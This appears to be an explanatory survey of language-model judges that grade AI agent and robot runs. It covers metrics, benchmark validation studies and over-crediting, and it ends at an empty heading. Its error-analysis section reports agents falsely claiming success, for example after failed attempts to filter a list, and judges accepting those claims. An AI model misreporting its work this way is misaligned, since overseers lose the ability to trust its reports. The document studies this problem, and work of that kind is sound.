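# Language models as judges of agent behaviour: consistency, calibration and reasoning before the score

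## How a language model grades an agent's run

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions. It reads the state of a web page, a phone or a code repository, chooses an action such as a click or a command, reads the result, and repeats this until it stops. A robot controlled by a model works in much the same way, with camera images in place of pages. The full record of one attempt, called a run, contains the task, each action, what the agent saw, and usually its stated reasons. Papers also call it a trajectory, a trace or a transcript. To find out which runs succeeded, many developers now give the record to another language model, called the judge, and ask it for a grade.

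Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, a test of judges for web agents, write a run as a sequence:

o₁, (r₁, a₁), o₂, (r₂, a₂), …, oₙ

Each o is an observation of the browser, each a is an action, and each r is the agent's reason for that action. No action follows the last observation, which shows the page as the agent left it. Success often depends on that final state rather than on what the agent wrote. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide Anthropic published in January 2026, therefore separates the transcript from the outcome. A booking agent may finish with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A judge that reads only the transcript has to rely on the agent's claim.

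### Why people grade runs with models

A program can also grade an agent's run. WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on simulated websites, pairs each task with a handwritten test that checks, for example, the final content of a page element. Such tests are fast and cheap, and they return the same answer every time, but they reject valid solutions that their writers did not foresee. Lù and colleagues describe a question about the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The test fails an agent that names Acadia National Park in a full sentence, because it accepts only the bare name. Anthropic describes a similar fault in CORE-Bench, another agent benchmark, where the grading penalised "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…".

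Checks on the agent's route can be stricter still. *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) discusses Android-in-the-Wild, a large collection of human demonstrations on phones. Under its standard metric, an agent sees the start of a demonstration and must predict the person's next action, so a different route to the same goal counts as an error. For some tasks, such as writing a comprehensive research report, nobody can write a good exact test, because whether a report is comprehensive depends on what the reader needed it for.

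People can grade agents' runs, but slowly. For their benchmark, Lù and colleagues had six specialists in web agents go through 1,302 runs. The specialists read the screenshots, actions and stated reasons, and answered three questions about each run. A research group can do that once, but a developer can't grade thousands of attempts this way after every change to an agent.

A language model grades faster than a person and more flexibly than a program, but developers need to test it before relying on its grades. The test requires reference labels, which are grades the tester treats as correct. These can come from people, a program or failures the tester planted. The accuracy a judge needs depends on how developers use its grades. Some estimate an agent's success rate, others prompt a second attempt, and others select runs for training. Over-crediting, or passing failed runs and scoring partial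 work as complete, is especially harmful in training because the agent learns to imitate its own failures.

The early large tests of model judges used chatbot answers. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 and human experts to choose between two answers. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 85% of votes, while two experts agreed with each other on 81%. Including ties, the figures were 66% and 63%. Pan and colleagues then applied the method to agents. Their three main judges agreed with WebArena's programmed tests on 74.4% to 82.1% of runs, and with human verdicts on 89.8% to 92.9% of runs on Android phones.

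### One grading call, step by step

Pan and colleagues use the instruction "Tell me the cost of my latest canceled order" as an example. The agent should open the user's profile, go to the list of orders, find the most recent cancelled one and report its total.

The developer first decides how much of the run to show the judge. The judge nearly always receives the instruction and the list of actions. Observations are harder to include because a long run contains many screenshots or pages of code. Pan and colleagues mostly supplied only the last screenshot because earlier ones had not helped in preliminary trials. They attributed this to the trouble models then had with long inputs. In another version, one model described the screenshots and a second graded the run from those descriptions. The first model did not receive the instruction because, when it knew the task, it tended to report page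 details that were not there. Lù and colleagues gave their judge the page address, action and stated reason at every step, plus the final page as either a screenshot or an accessibility tree (a text outline of the page's elements).

These choices limit which mistakes a judge can catch. Suppose the last screenshot in the example shows one cancelled order and its total, but not whether it was the latest one. A judge that doesn't have the earlier list of orders can only infer this from the agent's clicks and the reasons it gave.

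The rubric comes next. It gives the written criteria or describes each point on a scale, and can be a single question about success. Lù and colleagues ask four questions in their prompt: whether the actions achieved the goal, whether unnecessary actions risked side effects, how efficient the agent was, and whether it got stuck in a loop. Some prompts also include a correct answer for comparison, a method Zheng and colleagues call reference-guided grading. Anthropic warns that vague rubrics produce inconsistent judgments, and recommends letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide. Without that option, a judge that wasn't given the list of orders still has to choose pass or fail.

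The prompt also specifies an output format so that a program can find the grade. Lù and colleagues ask for the reasoning and each answer inside labelled tags, while Zheng and colleagues ask for a number in double square brackets. Sometimes the judge breaks the format and the program can't find a grade. The developer then has to ask the judge again, drop the run or count it as a failure, and each choice can change the reported success rate.

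Most systems read the grade from the judge's text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and assigns a probability to every candidate before it writes one. A developer with access to those probabilities can instead average the allowed scores, weighting each by its probability. In an example from *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which graded chatbot answers from 0 to 100, a judge puts 60% on "30" and 40% on "40", so the score is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 40 = 34. Some probability may fall on tokens that are not scores, so the formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) divides the weighted sum by the total probability of the allowed scores. *G-Eval* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) used probability-weighted scores for summaries and dialogue replies because the printed scores were almost always whole numbers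 and often clustered on one digit, which left many ties. GPT-4's token probabilities were not available at the time, so *G-Eval* sampled its grade 20 times and used the frequencies as the probabilities.

### Pass or fail, scales, criteria and pairs

Most developers first want to know whether the agent completed the task. A pass/fail grade shows this and is easy to check against a programmed test. However, an agent that found the right order but misread the total gets the same failing grade as one that never logged in.

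A numeric scale can separate runs that would get the same pass-or-fail verdict, if the rubric defines the numbers. Otherwise, a 7 out of 10 could mean the share of the task completed, the quality of the work, or the judge's confidence that the task succeeded. Developers often turn the number back into a verdict. Lù and colleagues describe a judge, NNetNav, that rates a web run from 1 to 5 and counts 4 or more as success. With a cut-off like that, a small shift in how the judge uses its scale can flip many verdicts.

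Per-criterion grading splits the rubric into separate questions. For an agent that handles refunds, Anthropic suggests statements such as "Resolution was clearly explained", and advises a separate judge call for each dimension. A developer can combine the answers by requiring every criterion to pass or by setting a threshold for the weighted total, and the two rules can produce different verdicts on the same run. Pan and colleagues mostly asked for one verdict on the whole run, but in their iOS experiments the judge sorted every step into one of three classes: the task is now complete, the step made progress, or the step did not help.

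In pairwise grading, the judge receives two answers or two runs and picks the better one or declares a tie. Zheng and colleagues point out that small differences between chatbot answers are easier to see side by side, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates. The order of presentation can also sway the choice, so they ask the judge twice, with the order swapped, and record a win only if the same answer wins both times. When the judge compares agent runs, a win does not mean that the agent completed the task, because the better of the two runs may still have failed.

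### Where reasoning can enter

A language model computes each new token from the tokens before it, so reasoning can affect a score only if it is written before the score.

Under most of the prompts above, the judge explains in its visible answer what the agent did before giving a score. This rationale becomes part of the input for the score. If the judge writes that the agent opened the latest cancelled order, the score will tend to follow from that statement, even if the statement is false.

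Other prompts put the score before the reasoning. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024) has GPT-4o grade chatbot answers by adding up points under a fixed list of criteria, printing the total, and only then explaining it in at most 100 words. The explanation may help a person who reviews the grade, but it cannot improve the grade because the total has already been printed.

Developers train some models to reason before they produce any visible answer, which is called native thinking. Users can often switch it off or set its effort level, and some providers hide part or all of the text. Native thinking complicates comparisons between asking for the score first and asking for the explanation first, because a model with it on will reason about the run before printing the score in either case. An experiment comparing the two orders means little unless its report states whether native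 thinking was on.

Papers use "chain of thought" for different practices, so a finding about one may not hold for the others. Liu and colleagues use it for a list of evaluation steps that the model writes from the task description and the criteria, before it has any summary to grade. This is closer to a longer rubric than to reasoning about a particular case. Zheng and colleagues use it for a prompt that tells the judge to solve the user's question itself before comparing two answers. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses it for a brief explanation before the judgment, again of chatbot answers.

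### Measuring a pass/fail judge

Suppose an agent makes 100 runs and the reference labels count 80 successes. The judge passes 90 runs, of which 76 are real successes.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run succeeded | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Run failed | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Raw agreement, the share of runs on which judge and reference match, is (76 + 6) / 100 = 82%. Precision, the share of passed runs that really succeeded, is 76 / 90 ≈ 84%. Both figures look respectable even though the judge passed 14 of the 20 failures.

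The two figures hide this because successes dominate both of them. A judge that passed every run without reading it would reach 80% on each measure, so this judge's reading has bought two points of agreement and about four of precision. The errors show once the successes and the failures have separate rates. Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of successes that the judge passes: 76 / 80 = 95%. Specificity is the share of failures that it fails: 6 / 20 = 30%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two:

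balanced accuracy = (0.95 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.625

Chance gives 0.5, and so does passing everything.

Cohen's kappa takes another route and subtracts the agreement that two graders would reach by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

To get the chance term, as *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* sets out, one multiplies the two graders' shares for each category and adds the products. The judge passes 90% of runs and the reference passes 80%, which gives 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72. For failures it is 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02. Chance agreement is then 0.74, and

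κ = (0.82 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) ≈ 0.31

where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The result depends on what counts as luck. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* lists several definitions, one of which has each grader toss a fair coin. Chance agreement would then be 0.50, and the same 100 runs would yield 0.64. Cohen's version, with each grader's own shares, is the one meant by "kappa" here.

Raw agreement has another weakness, which is that it moves with the agent's success rate even when the judge stays the same. *Mind your prevalence!* gives the relation:

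agreement = sensitivity × success rate + specificity × (1 − success rate)

In the example, agreement is 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.82. If the judge grades a weaker agent that succeeds in only 20 of 100 runs, with the same sensitivity and specificity, agreement falls to 0.95 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.43. Precision drops to about 25%, because 56 of the 75 runs the judge passes are failures. Kappa falls to about 0.12, while balanced accuracy stays at 0.625. In practice, sensitivity and specificity would probably change too, because a weak agent's failures may be easier to spot.

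In early work on web agents, Pan and colleagues graded a GPT-4 agent that solved about 15% of the tasks on WebArena. A judge that marked every run as a failure would have agreed with the programmed tests about 85% of the time, compared with 82.1% for their best judge. That judge would still have been useless, because it would have found none of the successes and had a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

The example judge's grades also give a success rate of 90%, when the true rate is 80%. A statistical correction can reduce this error if there is a labelled sample from which to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

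### Measuring numbers, and measuring the judge against itself

For numeric grades the plainest measure is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the judge's score and the reference score:

mean absolute error = (1/n) × Σ |judge's score − reference score|

Spearman correlation ignores the distances and compares the order. It replaces each score by its rank and computes the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. Without ties this comes to

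ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a run's two ranks and n is the number of runs.

A judge can rank runs correctly and still give them inaccurate scores. For example, if five runs have reference scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and the judge gives them 70, 75, 80, 85 and 95, the Spearman correlation is 1 but the mean absolute error is 31 points. A developer can rely on this judge to pick the best of the five runs, but one who passes every run scored above 60 will accept all five, although only two have reference scores that high.

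Score calibration is how closely a judge's scores match reference scores on the same scale. Probability calibration is how closely the judge's stated chances of success match how often runs succeed. It is good if, for example, about 70% of the runs given a 70% chance did succeed. A score of 70 may be exactly right for a run that completed 70% of its subtasks, but a 70% probability of success would be badly wrong, since that run certainly failed. The probability that a judge assigns to the word "pass" measures how likely the model is to write that word, and only a comparison with outcomes can establish whether it matches the chance of success.

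The Brier score is a common summary for probabilities. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so lower is better. Wang and colleagues use this squared error because an honest probability minimises it on average. The score depends on more than calibration. In the 100-run example, a judge that answered "80%" every time would be perfectly calibrated and would score 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. The pass/fail judge, with its verdicts read as 1 and 0, is wrong on 18 runs and scores 0.18. The judge that always answers "80%" therefore scores better, although its answers do not distinguish successes from failures.

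Repeatability is how often a judge gives the same grade to the same run when asked again in the same way, and measuring it requires no reference labels. If a judge passes a run on nine calls out of ten, two independent calls will match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Whenever two pass/fail verdicts on one run differ, one of them must be wrong, so poor repeatability is evidence of error. Good repeatability is much weaker evidence of correctness. Zheng and colleagues, who tried to make judges of chatbot answers give the same verdict when the order of the answers changed, noted that "high consistency may not imply high accuracy". The judge in the example could give the same grades every time it graded the 100 runs, passing the same 14 failures, and so have perfect repeatability but a balanced accuracy of 0.625.

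## Grades compared with human labels and programmed checks

The most direct way to test a judge is to have people grade the same runs and count the disagreements. Lù and colleagues ran the first large test of this kind on web agents, and found that about three in ten of the runs their best judges passed had actually failed. Teams that built agent benchmarks in 2026 reported much closer agreement with people, in two cases with a kappa near 0.9. Better models may explain part of the difference, but the newer teams also used different measures, asked narrower questions and gave the judge more of the answer, and these changes seem to matter at least as much.

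### The first large test

The runs came from four agents, built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL, working on five benchmarks. WebArena uses simulated websites, and VisualWebArena adds tasks that depend on images. AssistantBench uses the live web. WorkArena and its harder successor, WorkArena++, set office tasks on the business platform ServiceNow. Lù and colleagues kept 196 of the 1,302 runs for development and tested the judges on the other 1,106. Their experts could open the website when the screenshots were unclear, which the judges could not do.

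Three of the twelve judges came from earlier work. Two were versions of the judge by Pan and colleagues, upgraded to GPT-4o, and the third was NNetNav. The other nine were versions of a simpler judge by Lù and colleagues. They differed in the underlying model and in whether it received the final page as text or as a screenshot.

| Grader | Precision | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple judge, GPT-4o, page text | 69.8% | 83.1% | 87% |
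| Simple judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% | 88% |
| Pan and colleagues' judge, screenshot | 67.6% | 71.5% | 88% |
| NNetNav | 52.5% | 82.4% | 73% |
| The benchmarks' own programs | 83.8% | 55.9% | 96% |

The specificity column is calculated from precision, recall and the number of runs the experts marked as successes. The published success rates imply that this number was 295 of the 1,106 runs.

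No judge reached 70% precision, and Lù and colleagues conclude that judges were not yet good enough to select runs for training. The programmed checks erred mostly by rejecting successful runs. They rejected 130 of the 295 successes and passed 32 failures, while the best judge rejected 50 successes and passed 106 failures. The checks agreed with the experts on 85% of runs, and the best judge agreed on 86%.

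Precision also depends on how often the agents succeed, and only 27% of the test runs were successes. If the agents had succeeded 44% of the time, the best judge would have had a precision of about 83% with the same sensitivity and specificity. Its kappa on the web runs comes to about 0.66, which is the fairer number to compare with the newer studies.

Results also varied widely between benchmarks, which the averages don't show. The GPT-4o judge with page text had a precision of 94.6% on WorkArena, whose tasks are basic, and 63.0% on both VisualWebArena and WorkArena++. The programs also did best on WorkArena, where they passed no failed runs and recognised 91.9% of the successes. On AssistantBench they recognised only one of the eight successes. A developer therefore can't choose between a program and a judge from the overall figures.

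Over-crediting raised some agents' scores more than others. The GPT-4o judge put the Llama agent's overall success rate at 17.5%, close to the experts' 17.0%, but it put the Qwen agent's at 31.7%, compared with the experts' 22.3%. On WebArena this reversed a ranking. The experts gave the GPT-4o agent 42.3% and the Qwen agent 33.3%, while the judge gave them 50.0% and 52.6%. The programmed checks also ranked the Qwen agent higher, with 29.5% to the GPT-4o agent's 25.6%. So a developer who has measured a judge's inflation on one agent can't correct another agent's score by subtracting the same amount.

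### What the judges got wrong

Lù and colleagues read through the mistakes of a GPT-4o judge and describe four common kinds, without counting how often each occurred.

- The agent misread the page. A user asked for the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened an item from the first row, wrote that it was the right one, and the judge accepted this.
- The agent made a false claim about its own work. After several failed attempts to filter a list, it stated that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the statement in its own reasoning.
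- The judge overlooked part of the instruction. A user wanted the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent left the cereal in the cart, and the judge wrote that it had purchased it.
- The judge misunderstood an action. An agent found the driving time that the user had asked for, then reported the task as infeasible instead of answering. The judge noted that the time was on the screen and passed the run.

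All four examples are failed runs that the judge passed. In the first two, the judge accepted a false statement from the agent's stated reasons. A person can make the same mistake, but the experts had a screenshot of every step to check against, while the judges had at most the final page or another model's summary of what changed between pages.

One of the experiments suggests that even the final page did little for precision. Lù and colleagues gave a judge built on the smaller GPT-4o mini the final page as text, as a screenshot, as both or as neither:

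| Final page shown as | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot only | 64.5% | 78.3% |
| Text only | 61.5% | 86.1% |
| Both | 62.1% | 81.7% |
| Neither | 60.7% | 73.9% |

A judge that never saw the final page came within four points of the best version's precision, so it must have graded mostly from the actions and from what the agent wrote about them. Lù and colleagues also infer that extra information distracts the judge, because showing it both the text and the screenshot lowered precision compared with the screenshot alone. The evidence for this is weak, since it comes from one small model and a gap of 2.4 points, and recall was higher with both. Among the larger models, GPT-4o was slightly more precise with text and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with screenshots.

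The judges did far worse on side effects. The published figures imply that the experts found them in 72 of the 1,106 test runs, or 6.5%. The GPT-4o judge with page text caught 66 of these, but it flagged roughly 850 runs in total. Its precision was 7.7%, hardly better than the 6.5% it would have had by flagging every run. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with screenshots had the highest precision, 14.1%, but missed more than half of the cases.

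The question's wording is probably part of the problem. It asks whether the agent took unnecessary actions that *could* lead to unintended side effects, and almost any stray click could. Repetition was easier to judge because a loop is visible in the list of actions. The same GPT-4o judge found 97% of the runs with loops, with a precision of 80%, although just over half of all runs contained a loop.

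### Validation studies inside the 2026 benchmarks

The judges in that test use models from 2024 and early 2025. More recent evidence comes from teams that built a benchmark for agents, used a judge to score the agents, and checked a sample of the judge's grades against human grades.

*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants that read a user's images and choose from more than 500 software tools. A run passes only if the judge, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, answers yes to all five questions: whether the agent completed the main action, followed every detail, used its tools validly, avoided unintended changes and got its facts right. The judge receives the whole conversation, the images and the result of every tool call. It relies on those results and the state of the database, but not on the agent's own claims, which guards directly against two of the errors that Lù and colleagues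 describe.

For the validation, Ma and colleagues drew 20 runs from each of five agent set-ups. Three experts in building such agents labelled all 100 without seeing the judge's verdicts. They worked from the same material as the judge, including its instructions, the completion criteria and a list of what had changed in the database, and gave one verdict per run on whether the agent had completed the task. Any two experts agreed with a kappa of 0.78 on average. The judge agreed with the majority label on 86 runs, a kappa of 0.71. Ma and colleagues tried three other judges on the same sample, in which the experts passed 44 runs and failed 56:

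| Judge | Kappa | Failures passed (of 56) | Successes rejected (of 44) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.71 | 2 | 12 |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 0.74 | 10 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 0.68 | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 with thinking | 0.58 | 2 | 18 |

The Sonnet and Qwen judges differ by a single run in overall agreement, but Qwen passed five times as many failed runs as Sonnet. Kappa alone would not show this difference. Sonnet is therefore the better judge for selecting training runs, and Qwen is better for keeping as many good runs as possible. The choice of judge also changes the published scores. An agent built on Claude 4.5 Opus succeeds on 48.8% of the benchmark's tasks according to the Sonnet judge and 58.5% according to Qwen. The Qwen judge also favoured Qwen agents. It scored them 6.8 points higher than the Gemini judge did, but scored other agents only 1.3 points higher.

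Ma and colleagues advise reading their success rates as lower bounds because the Sonnet judge wrongly rejects more often than it wrongly passes. This is reasonable for strong agents but less safe for weak ones. With the error rates in the table, false passes would outnumber false rejections for any agent whose true success rate is below about 12%, and the weakest agent in the benchmark scored 11.6%. The false-pass rate is also uncertain because it is based on only two errors in 56 cases, and the true rate could be several times higher.

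In the same study, raw agreement overstated the reliability of a second judge, which checked whether the simulated user, a language model that plays the person asking for help, had behaved plausibly. The judge agreed with a human annotator on 77% of runs, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.14. The annotator had found only ten bad simulations, and the judge passed six of them.

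Ma and colleagues also score each run with a program that measures how close the final database is to the expected one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Among runs that scored 0.8 or more, the judge marked about half as failures (52% for GPT-5.4 and 48% for Claude 4.5 Opus). Typically the agent had done the main task but got a name wrong, missed an instruction or created something extra. Some of these rejections will be the judge's mistakes, given how many successes it rejected in the comparison with human labels. Still, a developer who used only this program and counted 0.8 as success would give many runs too much credit.

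*SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports closer agreement on a different kind of question. Its 842 tasks cover software, business, writing and other professional work, and each task has its own checklist. Some items concern the finished files, and others concern the steps the agent took. Two experts edited every checklist so that each item tests one thing and has explicit pass and fail conditions. The judge, GPT-5.5 at a very high reasoning effort, inspects both the run and the files the agent left behind.

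Li and colleagues compared the judge's grades with human labels on 941 checklist decisions across 50 tasks, all on runs by one agent, Claude Opus 4.8. They graded the runs twice with the judge. The two gradings differed from the human labels on 3.6% and 3.4% of decisions (kappas of 0.90 and 0.91) and from each other on 3.3%, so the judge disagreed with the human labels about as often as it disagreed with itself. Li and colleagues do not state how many people produced the labels or what those people saw. What they saw matters because an annotator who has already read the judge's answer is more likely to agree with it.

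Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report the highest agreement in *iPrefBench*, a test of phone agents on a simulated iPhone. The tasks leave out details, such as the size of the party in a request to book dinner, that the agent must infer from the user's history or ask about. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, receives the missing details, a profile of the user, and the screenshots and actions from every step. It marks about five criteria per task. Two human annotators labelled 100 runs, 50 each with no overlap. The judge agreed with them on 95.7% of criteria (kappa 0.89) and on 97% of verdicts for the whole task (kappa 0.94).

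| Study | Sample checked by people | Question put to the judge | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lù and colleagues | 1,106 web runs | Did the run succeed? | about 0.66 (calculated, best judge) |
| Ma and colleagues | 100 assistant runs, three experts each | Did the run pass five general criteria? | 0.71 |
| Li and colleagues | 941 decisions on 50 tasks | Did the run meet this checklist item? | 0.90–0.91 |
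| Ning and colleagues | 100 phone runs, one annotator each | Did the run meet this criterion, given the right answer? | 0.89 per criterion, 0.94 per task |

### Why the newer figures are higher

The table only modestly supports the obvious explanation, that the models are newer. Ma and colleagues asked much the same question as Lù and colleagues, using models at least a generation newer, and their four judges reached kappas between 0.58 and 0.74. The GPT-4o judge from the older study falls within that range. The comparison is rough because stronger agents also fail in subtler ways. About half of the failures of the best agents in *MM-ToolSandBox* came from misreading an image in otherwise correct work, which is harder to notice than a cereal box left in a cart. A judge that reaches the same kappa on harder runs may well be better. Grading the old web runs with current models would separate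 the effect of newer judges from the effect of harder runs.

The jump to 0.9 coincides with criteria written for the particular task. A judge asked "Did the agent reserve a table for three?" has to find one number, while a judge asked "Did the agent succeed?" has to work out what success means, find the relevant steps and weigh them. Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026) also use task-specific criteria in *TALK, EVALUATE, DIAGNOSE*. They turn each task into short notes such as "Agent should enable Wifi", ask the judge about one note at a time, and take a majority vote over several calls. Their judge sees only the log of the conversation and tool calls, so the method is easy to reuse with other agents, but it cannot detect a change that the log does not record.

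In *iPrefBench*, where a run must pass every criterion to pass a task, the judge and the annotators differed on 4.3% of criteria but only 3% of whole-task verdicts. Tasks have about five criteria each, so if the differences fell at random, roughly one task in five would contain at least one. Verdicts probably differed less often than that because the agents in this benchmark fail more than half of their tasks, and a run that has clearly failed one criterion fails the task however the judge marks the others. For an agent that nearly always succeeds, each error would flip a verdict, so agreement on whole tasks should be worse.

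In *SkillForgeBench*, small differences in grading added up. Li and colleagues had a second model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, grade the same 50 tasks. For Claude Opus 4.8, working with written guidance for each task, the average share of completion criteria passed fell only from 82.2% to 78.0%, but the share of tasks on which it passed every criterion fell from 52% to 30%. The three regraded agents stayed in the same order, so the ranking looks stable, but the headline number depends heavily on which model does the grading. The human labels favour GPT-5.5 here, with 54%.

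The effect of reference answers is harder to separate from that of itemised criteria, because the strongest results combine the two. Ning and colleagues tell the judge that the user wanted a table for three at 7:30 in the evening, so the judge only has to compare stated values with those on the screen, not decide what the user would have wanted. That is a sensible way to score a benchmark, where the answers are known, but it gives little evidence about a judge that monitors real users' requests, where nobody has written the answer down. Extra information also doesn't guarantee agreement. The judges in *MM-ToolSandBox* had completion criteria and a record of every database change, and they still differed from the majority label on 13 to 20 runs out of 100.

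The samples may also contain easier cases. Kappa corrects for how common passes are, but not for how obvious they are. When a checklist includes "the report exists" alongside "the analysis uses the right method", some of the agreement will come from items that are almost trivial to grade. Li and colleagues compared their judge with people only on runs by Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest agent they tested, so the agreement on the messier work of weaker agents is unknown. None of the three teams reports agreement separately for the hard runs.

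Finally, these teams were checking judges that they had designed and needed to rely on. There is no sign that anyone distorted the results, but this set-up favours good figures. Ma and colleagues picked Sonnet partly because it agreed best with the experts among the proprietary models they compared, and a model chosen this way tends to do slightly better on the sample than it will elsewhere. GPT-5.5 drafted the tasks and checklists in *SkillForgeBench* before it graded the runs, so it may find their wording unusually easy to apply. Li and colleagues did have two experts rate a sample of tasks and checklist items from 1 to 5, and 96% of the paired ratings were within one point of each other. But the average ratings were around 4.5, which left little room for larger differences. Lù and colleagues had less at stake, since a benchmark for judges is just as useful when the judges do badly on it.

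I would read the table differently if one study varied a single factor, for example by grading the same runs with and without the reference answers. For now, a kappa of 0.9 is good evidence that a current model can apply a clear, specific criterion to a record that contains the answer. For the broad question of whether an agent did what its user wanted, measured kappas are closer to 0.7.

### When the experts disagree

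Human labels contain errors and differences of opinion, which limit what a comparison can show. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, the reported agreement between pairs of experts implies that the three experts were unanimous on 84 runs and split two to one on the other 16, where changing one vote would have changed the reference label. Ma and colleagues describe the kappa of 0.78 between experts as a ceiling and their judge's 0.71 as close to it, but a good judge could exceed 0.78 because a majority of three is steadier than any one expert. The average expert matched the majority on about 95% of runs, compared with 86% for the judge. Each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, which raises the experts' figure a little, but the judge was still further behind than the two kappas suggest.

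Lù and colleagues measured agreement between annotators only on the GPT-4o agent's WebArena runs, where a second annotator gave the same success label on 89.3% of runs. If both annotators passed about 42% of runs, as the experts did on the test runs, kappa is again about 0.78. So on two quite different sets of tasks, specialists disagreed about whether a run succeeded in roughly one run in ten. *iPrefBench* has no such figure because a single annotator labelled each run, so we can't tell whether the judge or the annotator was wrong in each of the remaining disagreements.

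More annotators would average out slips of attention but would not help with a task that has two reasonable readings. Lù and colleagues had their experts discuss ambiguous runs until they reached a clear label. This gives every run a label but treats a judgement call as fact, so a judge that took the other reading is counted as wrong. Keeping the individual votes and reporting the judge's agreement separately for unanimous and split runs would at least show how much of its error falls on runs where people also differ.

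The experts in *MM-ToolSandBox* worked from the same instructions and records as the judge. This makes the comparison fair and tests whether the judge applies the rubric as a person would. But if the completion criteria are wrong, or the records leave out something that happened, the experts and the judge will make the same mistake, and comparing their grades will not reveal it.

Some grades can't be checked against an outcome. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) scores which of two conflicting values, such as fairness and loyalty, an agent's behaviour favours. Each rubric item is scored 0, 1 or 2, with a description of observable behaviour for each number, and every task comes with two model runs, one leaning towards each value. Psychologists proofread the rubrics and rewrote unsound items. These steps should help a judge and a person give the same score. But no one can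 check a database to find out whether an agent that reported a colleague's mistake was being fair or disloyal, and if two psychologists score the run differently, no further evidence will show which was right.

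## Grades of robot videos compared with recorded outcomes

An operator standing next to a robot can record whether it put an apple in a bowl, and in simulation a program can check the positions of the objects. These recorded outcomes are a firmer reference than a second reader's opinion. However, the judge has less evidence to work with, because it has only camera images and no tool results or database changes to check. In a 2026 comparison on runs from 14 sources, the best judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, or roughly one wrong verdict in four when successes and failures are weighted equally.

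### From camera frames to a verdict

The judges of robot runs are vision-language models, which take images or video as well as text. The developer gives the model the robot's instruction and a video or ordered still frames, sometimes from several cameras, and asks whether the robot completed the task.

*OSCAR* (Wu and Gao, 2026) includes the prompt it uses. GPT-5, set to high reasoning effort, receives 32 evenly spaced video frames and must return a 1 or 0 for success, a progress score from 0 to 100 and a one-sentence reason, in that order. Because the reason comes last, it can't affect the scores, but GPT-5's native thinking comes before them.

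If 32 frames are spread across a 40-second video, they are more than a second apart, so a brief slip can fall between two of them. The gripper can also hide the object from the camera. People find some of these videos hard to judge too. In *RoboGaze* (2026), a study of computer-generated robot videos, trained annotators judged whether each clip contained a failure. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.74, slightly lower than that of the experts who labelled web and assistant runs.

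### What happens to the verdict afterwards

Many robot developers use the judge's verdict as a training reward. The policy, the model that controls the robot, attempts a task many times, and training makes the actions that earned high rewards more likely. If the judge passes a failed attempt, training makes the actions in that attempt more likely too.

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained a robot arm on two tasks with three different sources of reward, and then measured how often it succeeded in 20 trials:

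| Source of the reward | Put the toy monkey on the towel | Open the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B, their own judge | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

With 20 trials, the gap between 75% and 50% is five successes and could be due to chance, but the gap between 75% and 10% is much too large to be. On the towel task, the robot time spent training on Gemini's grades brought almost no benefit.

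A judge's errors can do more damage when the judge also decides when an attempt is over. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) found that a smaller RoboReward model often gave its top score when the arm had picked up the wrong object. The system then reset the scene early and rewarded the mistake. Training with RoboReward raised the policy's success rate from 20% to 55%, compared with 85% for training with the paper's own judge, also called Robometer. In a two-stage task, where the judge also decided when to start the second stage, training with RoboReward produced no gain.

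Other developers use verdicts to score a policy. OSCAR generates video predicting what a camera would record if a robot carried out a given list of actions. Wu and Gao generated 455 videos, one for each of seven policies in each of 65 scenes, and took the share of a policy's videos that GPT-5 judged successful as its success rate. On average, these rates differed from the policies' real success rates by 1.73 percentage points.

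### Thirteen judges on fourteen sources

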